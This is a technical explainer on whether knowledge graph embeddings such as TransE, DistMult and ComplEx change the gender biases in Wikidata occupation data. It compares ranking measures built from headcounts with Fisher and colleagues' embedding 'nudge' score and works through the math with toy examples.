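# Do embedding algorithms change the biases in their training data? Comparing rankings from the data with rankings from the embeddings

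## What is compared: the data, the embedding and three meanings of "changed bias"

An embedding algorithm is a machine-learning method that turns the items in a body of data into lists of numbers, called vectors. The items may be the words in a collection of text, or the people, places and occupations in a database of facts. Other software then uses the vectors, since arithmetic on short lists of numbers is faster than searching the original data. Most such data contain social patterns (most of the engineers recorded are men, for example), and the vectors tend to reproduce them. It is much less clear whether the algorithm also changes them.

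Occupations in Wikidata make a convenient test case. Wikidata is the free, volunteer-maintained database of facts behind Wikipedia and its sister projects. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025) puts its size at about 119 million entries. Anyone can count the men and women it lists under each occupation and rank the occupations from most male to least. They can also train an embedding on the same facts, compute from the vectors how strongly each occupation is associated with being male, and rank the occupations again.

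*Diversity matters* (Das, Guda and colleagues, 2023) compares rankings of occupations from the data with rankings from the embeddings for thirteen countries and regions. In the counts from the data, the top of the male list almost everywhere included association football player, military personnel, politician and cricketer. The embedding algorithm TransE instead ranked sportsman, specialist, climber and referee highly, and ComplEx ranked adventurer, agent, charlatan and clergy highly. Das and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had changed the bias in the data. Whether that follows depends on how the algorithms produce the vectors, and on what "bias" and "changed" mean.

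### Facts as triples

Wikidata is a knowledge graph, a collection of facts stored as triples. Each triple has a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, as in (Marie Curie, has occupation, chemist). Gender is stored the same way, as in (Marie Curie, has gender, female). A person can have several triples with the same relation, such as one for each occupation they have had.

Knowledge graphs are missing many facts. Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021), in *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased*, found about nine million humans in a March 2021 copy of Wikidata, of whom 78% had a recorded gender and 70% a recorded occupation. Researchers designed knowledge graph embeddings mainly for link prediction, which is guessing the missing part of a triple, such as (Marie Curie, has occupation, ?).

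*Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues, 2016) points out that a person's country of birth follows from their city of birth. Nationality is harder to predict because someone born in Athens need not be Greek, so the algorithm has to treat birthplace as evidence, not proof. Gender can serve as evidence in the same way. If nearly all the bankers in the graph are men, being a man raises the odds of being a banker, and using gender helps the algorithm fit the graph.

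### How training produces the vectors

A knowledge graph embedding assigns every entity and every relation a vector, commonly of 20 to 200 numbers. A score function, a fixed formula, combines the three vectors of a triple into a numerical rating of how likely the triple is to be true. The vectors start out random, and training adjusts them until true triples score higher than false ones.

But a knowledge graph lists only facts that somebody believed to be true, so the false ones have to come from somewhere else. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, the paper that introduced TransE, made them by corruption: take a true triple and replace either its head or its tail (never both) with a random entity. (Marie Curie, has occupation, chemist) might become (Marie Curie, has occupation, cricketer). For each such pair, training tries to reduce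 the quantity

max(0, γ + score of corrupted triple − score of true triple)

where γ is a margin that the researcher chooses. If the true triple already wins by at least γ, the quantity is zero and nothing moves. Otherwise the algorithm nudges the vectors a little, so as to raise the true triple's score and lower the other one. It repeats this over the whole graph, up to a thousand times in the experiments of Bordes and colleagues.

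One weakness of the procedure is that a corrupted triple may be true. *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (Yang, Yih and colleagues, 2014) leaves out any corrupted triple that already appears in the graph, but this does not help with facts missing from the graph. A woman whose work as a physicist is not recorded in Wikidata can still be used in training as an example of someone who is not a physicist.

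TransE has the simplest score function of the three that matter here. It treats a relation as a step from one place to another. Writing h, r and t for the vectors of head, relation and tail, the score is

TransE: −‖h + r − t‖

that is, minus the distance between the point where the step lands and the point where the tail sits. A perfect fit scores zero and everything else scores below zero.

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Let Marie Curie be (0.6, 0.8) and "has occupation" be (0.4, −0.7), so their sum is (1.0, 0.1). Let chemist be (1.0, 0.0), geologist (0.8, 0.6) and cricketer (0.0, 1.0), and let distance be the horizontal gap plus the vertical one. Chemist is then 0.1 away from the sum and scores −0.1, while geologist scores −0.7 and cricketer −1.9. With a margin of 1, the corrupted triple with cricketer causes no adjustment, because chemist scores 1.8 higher. Chemist scores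 only 0.6 higher than geologist, however, so training would pull chemist closer to the sum and push geologist away. All the entity vectors here have length one, a rule Bordes and colleagues imposed because training could otherwise meet the margin just by making the vectors longer.

Gender affects the occupation vectors by the same mechanism. Every woman's vector plus the "has gender" step should land near the point for female, so training moves the women's vectors towards one region and the men's towards another. If mostly men hold an occupation, the men's vectors then have the most influence on its position. The same vectors also have to fit birthplaces, employers, prizes and football clubs, so gender is only one of many influences on them.

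Occupations are also hard for TransE to represent. Bourli (2021), in *Bias in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, gives the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who was a painter and an engineer. TransE tries to place both occupations at the same point relative to Leonardo, so it treats painter and engineer as similar, which they are not. Yang and colleagues' measurements support this for relations that link one head to many tails. On a subset of Freebase, an older knowledge graph, TransE ranked the correct tail in its top ten only 17.4% of the time, against 46.7% for another algorithm, DistMult. Where many heads also share each tail, as with occupations, the two performed almost equally (57.5% for TransE and 58.8% for DistMult).

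DistMult, which Yang and colleagues introduced, multiplies where TransE adds:

DistMult: Σₖ rₖhₖtₖ

At each position k in the vectors, it multiplies the head's, relation's and tail's numbers, then sums the products. The relation's numbers determine how much each position counts. Since multiplication ignores order, swapping head and tail leaves the score unchanged. For example, (Marie Curie, parent of, Irène Joliot-Curie) and its reverse come out equally likely, which is a defect.

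ComplEx, the algorithm of Trouillon and colleagues, repairs this with complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part (a multiple of i, the square root of −1):

ComplEx: Re(Σₖ rₖhₖt̄ₖ)

The bar over t reverses the sign of the tail's imaginary part, and Re keeps only the real part of the result. For example, if each vector has a single position and the relation is i, the parent is 1 and the child is i, the true triple scores i × 1 × (−i) = 1, while the reverse scores i × i × 1 = −1. Trouillon and colleagues tested this on an artificial graph of 30 entities with one relation that runs both ways and one that never does. DistMult got only the two-way relation right. This defect probably does little direct harm when ranking occupations, because there is no need to score the reversed triple, in which chemist has the occupation Marie Curie. It matters more for the comparison of rankings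 that the three formulas fit the same triples in different ways and are not mathematically guaranteed to put the occupations in the same order.

Word embeddings are trained on running text rather than triples. The algorithm adjusts the vectors to predict which words occur near each other, typically within a few words on either side, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. If "nurse" often appears near "she" and "engineer" near "he", the vectors will reflect this, even if no sentence states that nurses are women. In a knowledge graph, however, gender has its own entity and relation, as Bourli notes, so one knows where to look for it. The two kinds of embedding can also be combined. Yang and colleagues tried starting their entity vectors from ready-made word vectors, in which case the base data (the data behind the embedding) includes both the text and the graph.

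### Bias as a measured association

"Bias" here means a measured association between a group and an item, whether or not the association is objectionable. An occupation has a male bias, in the data or in the embedding, if it is associated with men more than with women by some stated measure.

Nuns and bankers show why the distinction is needed. *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings* (Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues, 2019) reports 1,754 women and 8 men among the nuns in Wikidata, and 6,664 men and 280 women among the bankers. The paper's embedding associated nuns with women and bankers with men. Hardly anybody would want to correct the first association, since a nun is a woman by definition. But banking doesn't require a man, and the count of bankers reflects who could get into the profession and, presumably, who gets an entry in Wikidata. A formula that works on counts or vectors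 cannot distinguish these cases, so somebody has to decide which occupations ought to be neutral. Fisher and colleagues declined to draw up a fixed list because, they argued, the answer depends on the user and the application.

Other researchers include unfairness in the definition of bias. Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, a survey of social bias in knowledge graphs, use "bias" only for systematic differences in how groups appear that discriminate unfairly. They also argue that accuracy does not excuse bias. A graph in which every president of the United States is male is correct, but an algorithm that infers from it that a woman cannot become president is wrong about the law. This seems right, but it is an objection to how the association is used, and we can measure the association without settling that objection.

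*Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* (Das and Soni, 2025), a later study from the same group as the two rankings, defines bias differently. It counts a link predictor as biased if it is less accurate for one group, for example if it predicts women's occupations less accurately than men's. An embedding could associate banker strongly with men and still be equally accurate for both sexes, so results under this definition do not carry over to the definition based on such associations.

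### Transfer, amplification and alteration

Bias can survive the passage from data to embedding in more than one way, and three separate claims are in play.

- **Transfer**: a bias in the data reappears in the embedding. Occupations that go with men in the graph also go with men in the vectors.
- **Amplification**: the bias reappears larger, with both sizes measured on a common scale.
- **Alteration**: the order of the biased items changes, so that the most male occupation in the data is no longer the most male in the embedding.

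The literature often blurs these three meanings. But Bourli separates the first two, using one set of tests for whether bias passes into the vectors and another for whether it grows. Kraft and Usbeck report that embeddings model the biases of the graph or amplify them, and do not mention order. Das and Soni write of "amplifications or alterations", as if evidence for one were evidence for the other.

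It would not, as a small invented example shows. The numbers below stand for male bias on a common scale, where zero is neutral.

| Occupation | Data | Embedding A | Embedding B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chef | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Tailor | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In Embedding A, pilot drops from first place to last, but the average bias stays the same. This is alteration without overall amplification. In Embedding B, every bias doubles and the order stays the same, so a comparison of rankings would not detect the change. Both embeddings transfer bias, at least in the sense that all three occupations still lean male, though A does not preserve their relative strengths.

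Fisher and colleagues' results include a real case of changed bias. Wikidata had 21,781 male priests and 270 female ones, more men and fewer women than among the bankers. Yet banker scored higher than priest, 0.121 against 0.089, on their measure of bias in the vectors, which records how an occupation's score changes when a person's vector becomes "more male". They could not explain this, and said that the interconnected nature of graphs makes the reason hard to diagnose.

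We cannot infer amplification from those figures, because 0.121 and a headcount have no common unit. Embedding scores also have no fixed scale. Doubling every number in every DistMult vector makes each score eight times as large but does not change the order of any list of candidates. This is a good reason to compare ranks instead of scores. But ranks do not record the size of the bias, so a changed ranking alone is not enough to conclude that an algorithm has made anything more biased.

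### Where a changed association could matter

The two kinds of change would cause harm in different applications. Order matters when software uses the top of a ranked list. A link predictor that fills in missing occupations will propose its few highest-ranked candidates, so if the embedding has moved an occupation up for men and down for women, the proposals change even where the average bias is the same. Order also matters in recommendation, because a shopper sees only the first few suggestions. Bordes and colleagues mention graphs of this kind, in which the entities are users and products and the relations are buying or rating.

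Fact checking is more vulnerable to amplification. Fisher and colleagues imagine a system that scores each new triple before adding it to the database. If the embedding associates politician with men, a true statement that a woman is a politician gets a lower score and is less likely to be added. If the system accepts everything above a fixed threshold, a wider score gap between men and women excludes more true facts about women, even if the ranking of occupations doesn't change.

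Search engines and voice assistants also draw on knowledge graphs, so the graphs' contents can reach the public quickly. In July 2018, Google's and Apple's assistants wrongly reported that the comic-book writer Stan Lee had died. Radstok and colleagues trace the story to a faulty script that a volunteer had run on Wikidata, although neither company confirmed this. The fault was probably in the data, not in an embedding.

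Since October 2025 Wikimedia Deutschland has offered public embeddings of Wikidata, and it suggests uses from AI-assisted search to fact-checking tools. The embeddings cover about 23 million items, according to *Add Wikidata Vector Database to WMF infrastructure for easy access*, a 2026 request on the Wikimedia projects' task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator. A model from the company Jina AI produces these vectors, rather than TransE or one of its relatives. That model learned from large amounts of text before it processed any Wikidata entry, so any bias in the vectors could come from that text as well as from Wikidata.

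## Ranking items by bias in the base data

To rank occupations by how male they are, one needs a number for each occupation, and the obvious way to get one is to count people. Das and colleagues used a data bias score that Bourli and Evaggelia Pitoura had proposed in a 2020 conference paper. Suppose the data record M men and F women, and that Mₒ of the men and Fₒ of the women have occupation o. Then

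data bias score = Mₒ/M − Fₒ/F

which is the share of all men who have the occupation minus the share of all women who do. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means a male bias. If 300 of 1,000 men and 50 of 1,000 women are footballers, footballer scores 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.

Hardly any occupation scores exactly zero, so the method needs a threshold t. Occupations above t count as male-biased, those below −t as female-biased, and those in between as neutral. Changing t can move an occupation from one group to another, but it doesn't change the order of occupations by score. To choose t, Bourli's 2021 thesis plots the number of neutral occupations for different values of t and takes the value at which that number rises sharply. For a part of Wikidata with 1,681,901 men and 336,187 women, this value was 0.0001, which gave 275 male-biased occupations, 146 female-biased ones and 79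 neutral ones. On a subset of Freebase, the same procedure gave 0.001 for bias by religion and 0.01 for bias by ethnicity, so there is no standard value of t.

A fixed threshold is much stricter for common occupations than for rare ones. In Bourli's Wikidata data, an occupation with 600 people is neutral if between 12% and 21% of them are women. With 60,000 people, the share would have to be between 16.6% and 16.7%. An occupation held by fewer than one in 10,000 men and fewer than one in 10,000 women counts as neutral even if everyone in it is a man. Bourli avoided this by keeping only occupations with more than 500 people, whereas Das and colleagues required only one man and one woman. Their examples of neutral occupations include epidemiologist and hydrologist, which may be neutral mainly because few people have them.

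### Shares or headcounts

The score compares the share of men who have an occupation with the share of women who do. Bourli calls this the "equal opportunity" approach, in which an occupation is neutral if a man and a woman are equally likely to have it. Under the alternative, "equal number", an occupation is neutral if it contains as many women as men. The two approaches can give opposite directions of bias. In the thesis's example, there are 1,000 men and 100 women, and 90 of the men and 80 of the women have a particular occupation. That occupation leans slightly male by headcount but strongly female by shares, with a score of 0.09 − 0.80 = −0.71.

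The same disagreement occurs in Wikidata. Men made up 83% of the people in Bourli's data, so an occupation that was 80% male would count as female-biased. The most female-biased occupations were actor, singer, model, writer and television actor, and writer could be on that list even if most of the writers were men.

Bourli chose equal opportunity, arguing that an imbalance between men and women in the data affects the embeddings. The evidence came from ten synthetic graphs, each with 100,000 people and 200 occupations. In five graphs half the people were men, and in the other five 70% were. In the graphs with more men, the embeddings' predictions leaned towards men even for many female occupations. This supports the choice only indirectly, because the experiment compared two versions of equal opportunity (the difference between the shares and their ratio) and never scored the occupations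 by equal number.

The ratio of men to women in an occupation, Mₒ/Fₒ, equals the ratio of the two shares multiplied by M/F. Since M/F is the same for every occupation, switching from the ratio of shares to the ratio of headcounts moves the neutral point but doesn't change the ranking. The thesis also has a difference version of equal number, (Mₒ − Fₒ)/(Mₒ + Fₒ), which rises and falls with Mₒ/Fₒ. Its four definitions therefore produce only two rankings, one from the difference between shares and one from the other three definitions.

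### One dataset, two rankings

The thesis gives an example meant to show that ranking by ratio and ranking by difference can disagree, but the example depends on an arithmetic error. In a dataset of 1,000 men and 100 women, one occupation has 200 men and 10 women, and another has 800 men and 10 women. The first occupation has 20% of the men and 10% of the women, a ratio of 2, while the second has 80% and 10%, a ratio of 8. The second is therefore more male by both measures. The two rankings do disagree in an invented dataset of 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

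| Occupation | Men | Women | Difference of shares | Ratio of shares | Natural log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footballer | 300 | 50 | 0.250 | 6 | 1.79 |
| Politician | 200 | 100 | 0.100 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Engineer | 60 | 15 | 0.045 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Priest | 30 | 2 | 0.028 | 15 | 2.71 |
| Admiral | 10 | 1 | 0.009 | 10 | 2.30 |

The order by difference is footballer, politician, engineer, priest, admiral. The order by ratio is priest, admiral, footballer, engineer, politician. Taking the logarithm of the ratio doesn't change the order, but it makes the scale symmetrical, so that ratios of 6 and 1/6 become 1.79 and −1.79. All five occupations lean male by every measure, but which one leans most depends on the measure.

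Differences favour common occupations because the difference can never exceed the share of men who have the occupation. Only 1% of the men are admirals, so admiral could not score above 0.010 even if there were no female admirals. Politician scores ten times that, although a third of the politicians are women. The ratio does not depend on the occupation's size, so 300 men and 30 women would give the same value as 10 men and 1 woman. But very high ratios are easier to reach with few people. With 50 female footballers, the ratio for footballer could not exceed 20 even if every man in the data played football, while an occupation with one woman needs only 21 men to exceed 20.

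The difference also depends on how finely the data divide occupations. Suppose an editor replaced footballer with five playing positions, each with 60 men and 10 women. Each position would score 0.05 and politician would rank first, though nobody's job had changed. The ratio for each position would still be 6. Wikidata has such divisions. For example, it lists both actor and television actor.

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) met the same problem with words in *Fightin' Words*, which compares what Democrats and Republicans said about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. When they ranked words by difference of proportions, the most Democratic words included "to", "my" and "and", and the most Republican included "the" and "of". Ranking by the logarithm of the odds ratio, which is closely related to the ratio of shares, instead brought up odd words such as "bankruptcy" and "Chinese".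 Few people would call "bankruptcy" one of the words that most divide the parties on abortion, although it did have a connection with the debate, because a Democratic senator wanted to stop people who protested at abortion clinics from using bankruptcy to avoid fines.

A dataset's bias ranking depends on whether bias is measured as a difference or a ratio. The difference is useful for finding where men's and women's occupations diverge for the most people, while the ratio is useful for finding which occupations are most nearly closed to women. The choice of measure can determine the result of a comparison between data and embeddings. An embedding that reproduced the ratio ranking perfectly would appear to have changed the bias if a researcher compared it with the difference ranking.

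Bourli chose the difference because it gives weight to popular occupations, whose vectors she expected to carry the most bias because many triples mention them. In the synthetic graphs, TransE's predictions fitted this expectation better when she ranked occupations by difference. For TransH, a variant of TransE, that was true only where men outnumbered women. This is a sensible way to find a data score that predicts what embeddings will do. But it is a rather circular way to choose the reference ranking for judging embeddings, because the score is selected partly for its agreement with them.

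### How far to trust a ratio

A ratio of 15 that depends on two women deserves less confidence than a ratio of 6 that depends on fifty. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, show how to put a number on this. They measure bias in text with pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

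PMI(x, y) = log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each word on its own. To find the gender bias of "nurse", they take its PMI with a list of female words (she, her, woman and so on) and subtract its PMI with a list of male ones. The overall frequency of "nurse" cancels out, which leaves

log[ p(nurse | female words) / p(nurse | male words) ]

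In the English Wikipedia, this log ratio was about 1.32, so "nurse" was about 3.7 times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male one. The log ratio in the table has the same form, except that it uses "among women" instead of "near a female word" and swaps the sexes.

The log ratio is also close to the log odds ratio, provided that the item is rare. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For admiral, the ratio of shares is 10 and the odds ratio is 10.1. For footballer, which is not rare, they are 6 and 8.1. The connection is useful because statisticians have a simple formula for the standard error of a log odds ratio. In the notation used here, for rare items, it is

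standard error ≈ √(1/Mₒ + 1/Fₒ)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the log ratio. The smaller of the two counts dominates. For priest, the formula gives √(1/30 + 1/2) = 0.73, and the interval for the ratio runs from 3.6 to 63. For admiral it runs from 1.3 to 78, and for footballer from 4.4 to 8.1. The counts therefore can't establish which of the three is the most male, although they do place footballer above politician, whose interval is 1.6 to 2.5.

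An embedding learns from the Wikidata graph itself and not from a sample of it, so the ratio of 15 has no sampling error as a description of that graph. The interval still shows how easily the ranking could have come out differently. If a volunteer adds one more female admiral, the ratio halves and admiral drops below footballer in the ranking by ratio. The difference only goes from 0.009 to 0.008, and no occupation changes place in the ranking by difference. If a volunteer instead deletes the only female admiral, the ratio becomes infinite.

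Each way of handling zero counts affects the top of the list. A revised version of the PMI paper, *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021), adds a small number to every count. Das and colleagues require at least one man and one woman per occupation, which excludes the most one-sided occupations, those that only men have. Monroe and colleagues argue that raising the minimum doesn't solve the problem either. Their example is a published list of the baby names that best signify highly educated parents. The list required at least ten babies per name, and its top entries, such as Lucienne and Dov, probably had barely more than ten.

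They first tried to fix this by dividing each log odds ratio by its standard error and ranking by the result, a z-score. The Senate lists then made more sense, with words about babies on the Republican side and words about women and their rights on the Democratic side, though "the" and "of" were still too prominent. For the five occupations, the z-scores are 13.1 for footballer, 6.2 for politician, 4.9 for engineer, 3.7 for priest and 2.2 for admiral, which happens to be the same order as ranking by difference. But a z-score measures how strong the evidence for a bias is, so it grows with the number of people even when the ratio stays the same. Ranking by z-score therefore favours common occupations, as ranking by difference does, though for a different reason.

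A rare item may also be biased even if its result is weak. The revised PMI paper found a significant gender bias in Wikipedia for "nurture" but not for its rarer synonym "nourish", and could not establish whether "nourish" was unbiased or there was too little data to detect a bias. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) found that the PMI measure did not clearly depend on word frequency, but individual rare words can still score far from zero by chance.

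### What the counts leave out

All these scores take the recorded facts as given. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) found that 80% of the people it examined had a recorded sex or gender, but only 38% had a recorded citizenship. Das and colleagues used citizenship to assign people to countries, so their method leaves out anyone whose citizenship is not recorded. The 2026 study also tested the gaps, including those in occupation, and found that they were not completely random.

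The effect of these gaps on a ranking depends on their pattern. If editors omit the same fraction of occupations for men and women, every difference shrinks by the same factor and every ratio stays the same, so neither order changes. If they omit a larger fraction of women's occupations, but do so evenly across all fields, the ratios of men to women all rise by the same factor and keep their order, while the order by difference can change. If they tend to omit women's work in particular fields, both orders can change.

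Many people also have no Wikidata entry. Kraft and Usbeck cite research that women face higher barriers to getting a biographical entry, and they note that the most frequent occupation in Wikidata is researcher, a job that only about 2% of people in the United States have. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on Wikidata's gaps, reports mixed evidence on whether Wikidata exaggerates the real-world gender gap. Comparing the data with the embedding doesn't require settling that question, because the embedding learned from the graph, not from the world. But the mix of entries still affects which occupations count as male-biased. The 2026 study found that 71% of the people with a recorded gender were male, compared with 83% in Bourli's data. An occupation that is 80% male would therefore be female-biased in Bourli's data and male-biased in the newer data.

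The scores also cover only two genders. Das, Soni and colleagues restricted their study to men and women because Wikidata records so few non-binary people. In the 2026 study, 0.02% of those with a recorded gender, or about a thousand people, had a label for non-binary or trans people. Wikidata's labels for trans men and trans women are separate from "male" and "female", so a count that uses only "male" and "female" leaves out people recorded as trans or non-binary. Ratios comparing the share of non-binary people in each occupation with the share of everyone else would be useless, because with about a thousand people spread over hundreds of occupations, most of the counts would be zero or close to it.

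## Ranking items by bias in the embedding

An embedding contains no headcounts, so an embedding bias score has to measure how male an occupation is from its vector. Das and colleagues took their score from Fisher and colleagues, who shift people's vectors towards "male" and record which occupations become more likely. This procedure is usually more complicated than necessary. For several score functions it reduces to a single product of vectors, which limits what the ranking can show.

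### Why distance and pairs of people mislead

Researchers usually measure bias in word embeddings by closeness. "Engineer" has a male bias if its vector is closer to the vectors of male words than to those of female words. Fisher and colleagues argue that closeness is misleading in a knowledge graph, because a link predictor never compares a person directly with an occupation. TransE first adds the vector for "has occupation" to the person's vector. In the earlier two-dimensional example, Marie Curie is at (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.4 away from geologist, 0.8 from cricketer and 1.2 from chemist, so by distance alone chemist is her least likely occupation. Adding "has occupation" moves her to (1.0, 0.1), which is 0.1 away from chemist, so chemist becomes her most likely occupation.

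Another method is to compare occupations' scores for a man and a woman. Fisher and colleagues took each occupation's score for Barack Obama in a TransE embedding of Wikidata and subtracted its score for Michelle Obama. The twenty most "male" occupations included zoologist, supervillain and ballet dancer. The most "female" was lawyer, although Wikidata had 55,205 male lawyers and 5,691 female ones. Military commander was also among the twenty most "female", although Wikidata had 1,077 male military commanders and no female ones. Using Donald and Melania Trump instead produced almost entirely different lists, which shared three "male" occupations and one "female" occupation with the Obamas' lists.

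The arithmetic shows what went wrong. This version of TransE uses a dot product instead of a distance, which means multiplying two vectors position by position and adding up the results. With h for the person, r for "has occupation" and o for the occupation, the score is

(h + r) · o

Subtracting Michelle Obama's score from Barack Obama's cancels r and leaves (Barack − Michelle) · o. The difference between their vectors reflects all the differences between them in the graph, such as offices held and places of birth, and gender is only a small part of it.

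Averaging over many men and women would remove most of these accidents. Fisher and colleagues decided against it because men hold some occupations more often than women do, so the average would mostly show that the embedding assigns people their correct occupations. They wanted to know whether gender alone makes an occupation more likely. That aim is reasonable, but it makes their score a worse match for the data bias score. The data bias score is an average over men minus an average over women, so the measure they rejected is arguably its closest counterpart in the embedding.

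### Nudging people towards "male"

Fisher and colleagues' own method leaves the trained embedding as it is and changes one person's vector at a time.

1. Take the person's score for (person, has gender, male) and subtract the score for (person, has gender, female).
2. Move the person's vector a small step in the direction that increases this difference fastest. The step size, α, is 0.01.
3. Score every occupation for the person before and after the step, and record the change.
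4. Average the changes over all the people in the graph and rank the occupations by the result, the nudge score.

To find the most female occupations, they swapped male and female in the first step. They left out nearly all occupations with fewer than 20 people. The table gives some of the results for Wikidata, with each occupation's position in its list.

| List and position | Occupation | Men | Women | Nudge score |
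|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, 1 | Baritone | 44 | 0 | 0.132 |
| Male, 2 | Military commander | 1,077 | 0 | 0.128 |
| Male, 3 | Banker | 6,664 | 280 | 0.121 |
| Male, 5 | Engineer | 27,333 | 1,124 | 0.103 |
| Male, 16 | Priest | 21,781 | 270 | 0.089 |
| Female, 1 | Nun | 8 | 1,754 | 0.174 |
| Female, 7 | Homekeeper | 1 | 322 | 0.120 |
| Female, 10 | Activist | 1,344 | 2,102 | 0.110 |
| Female, 11 | Nurse | 212 | 1,896 | 0.108 |

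This is a large improvement on the Obama test. Military commander has moved from the female list to second place on the male list, and every occupation in the table leans toward the gender with the higher count. Fisher and colleagues report a strong but imperfect correlation with the counts. The clearest exception is that banker ranks above priest, although priest is more male by both the difference and the ratio of shares.

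The top of the male list also looks more like a ranking by ratio than one by difference. Nine of its twenty occupations have fewer than 1,000 men, among them luthier (261 men, no women) and chess composer (614 men, 4 women). Ranking by difference would put most of these nine far down the list.

Another apparent mismatch disappears if we compare shares instead of counts. Fisher and colleagues also nudged people's embeddings from African American towards Jewish, and publisher came out as a Jewish occupation, although Wikidata had 18 African American publishers and 16 Jewish ones. They took this as a sign that their method finds biases that counts would miss. But Wikidata had 16,280 African Americans and 1,588 Jewish people, so about 1% of the Jewish people were publishers, compared with 0.1% of the African Americans. Shares agree with the embedding on the direction of the bias for nineteen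 of the twenty occupations in that list, including publisher. The exception is restaurateur, which had one Jewish person and 21 African Americans.

Fisher and colleagues also trained a second algorithm, ComplEx, on a subset of Freebase. Detective, trumpeter and gangster were near the top of the male list, while association football player, with 13,321 men and 227 women, was twelfth. They trained TransE on the same data but left a systematic comparison to future work. A rough comparison of their published lists shows that TransE and ComplEx share twelve of their twenty most female occupations but only four of their twenty most male ones. So the choice of algorithm can change much of the list even when the data and the bias measure stay the same.

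### What the nudge score measures

The first step of the method, with g for "has gender", gives

(h + g) · male − (h + g) · female = (h + g) · (male − female)

To increase this fastest, one moves h in the direction male − female. That direction is the same for everybody, so each person's vector becomes h + α(male − female). The change in an occupation's score is then

(h + α(male − female) + r) · o − (h + r) · o = α(male − female) · o

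The person, h, has dropped out, and so have both relations.

For example, let male be (1, 0) and female (0, 1), so that male − female is (1, −1). Let engineer be (0.7, 0.3) and nurse (0.2, 0.9). Marie Curie moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.61, 0.79). Her score for engineer rises from 0.730 to 0.734, and her score for nurse falls from 0.290 to 0.283. Anyone else in the graph, male or female, would get the same changes of 0.004 and −0.007.

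The nudge score therefore has the same form as the Obama test, with male − female in place of Barack − Michelle. It probably works better because the vectors for male and female have to fit the gender triples of millions of people, while the vectors for Barack and Michelle each have to fit the facts about only one person.

DistMult gives a similar result. Its score adds up products of the form rₖhₖoₖ, so each of the person's numbers is multiplied by something that doesn't depend on the person. The fastest direction at position k is gₖ(maleₖ − femaleₖ), and the change in the occupation's score is

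α Σₖ gₖrₖ(maleₖ − femaleₖ)oₖ

For ComplEx, the same steps give

α Re(Σₖ rₖḡₖ(maleₖ − femaleₖ)ōₖ)

where the bars again reverse the sign of the imaginary part. The person drops out of both formulas because both score functions are linear in the head entity. The relations stay, however. Each position counts in proportion to how much "has gender" and "has occupation" use it, and a position where the two relations have opposite signs counts in reverse.

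For these three score functions, using one person gives the same result as averaging over nine million, and so would using a vector of random numbers. The female ranking adds no information because swapping male and female reverses the sign of every score, so the most female occupations are those at the bottom of the male ranking.

The step size α doesn't affect the ranking, because doubling α doubles every score. Fisher and colleagues state that for TransE the result is independent of α, but the size of the scores does depend on it. Banker's 0.121 looks small only because α is 0.01. Dividing by α gives 12.1, the amount by which banker's score would rise if a person moved by the whole difference between female and male. For comparison, the largest gap in the Obama test was 8.66.

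### When the person does not drop out

The original TransE uses a distance, and then the result depends on which distance. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings*, worked out the nudge score for the squared straight-line distance. For one person it is proportional to

−(h + r − o) · (male − female)

This does depend on h. But if the average is over the same people for every occupation, the part with h and r shifts all the scores by the same amount, and the ranking again depends only on (male − female) · o. Du and colleagues instead averaged over the people in each occupation, so the shift differs between occupations and can change their order.

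The ranking also depends on the person under the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences at each coordinate. When TransE predicts gender, it places the person at h + g on a given coordinate. If that point lies between female and male, moving it towards male also takes it further from female, and the method moves the person by 2α. If the point lies beyond both, moving it changes the two distances equally, so the method doesn't move the person. Whether a move raises an occupation's score depends on which side of the occupation the person starts on.

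The table shows this for three people in an embedding with only one position. Female is at 0, male at 1 and the occupation at 0.6. "Has gender" adds 0.1 and "has occupation" subtracts 0.1.

| Person | h | h + g | Movement | h + r | Change in occupation's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.7 | −0.02 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

The nudge towards male makes the occupation more likely for A, less likely for B, and no more or less likely for C. On average the occupation is neutral, but it would be male-biased among people like A and female-biased among people like B. With a dot product, the change would be 0.006 for all three people. The female ranking is still almost the reverse of the male one, because reversing a small step reverses the change in score unless the step moves the person past the occupation.

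Das and colleagues used the L1 distance for TransE and dot products for ComplEx. They trained each algorithm once, on the combined graph of all thirteen countries and regions, and then averaged the nudge score over the people of each place separately. Under TransE, an occupation's score can therefore differ from place to place. The ComplEx score doesn't depend on the person, so an occupation has the same score everywhere, and two countries' rankings can differ only in which occupations they include.

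### Projecting occupations onto a gender direction

Bourli takes female − male as the gender direction and calculates how far each occupation's vector extends along it. The length of this projection gives the size of the bias. To determine whether the bias is male or female, she checks which of the two words' vectors has the higher cosine similarity to the occupation's vector.

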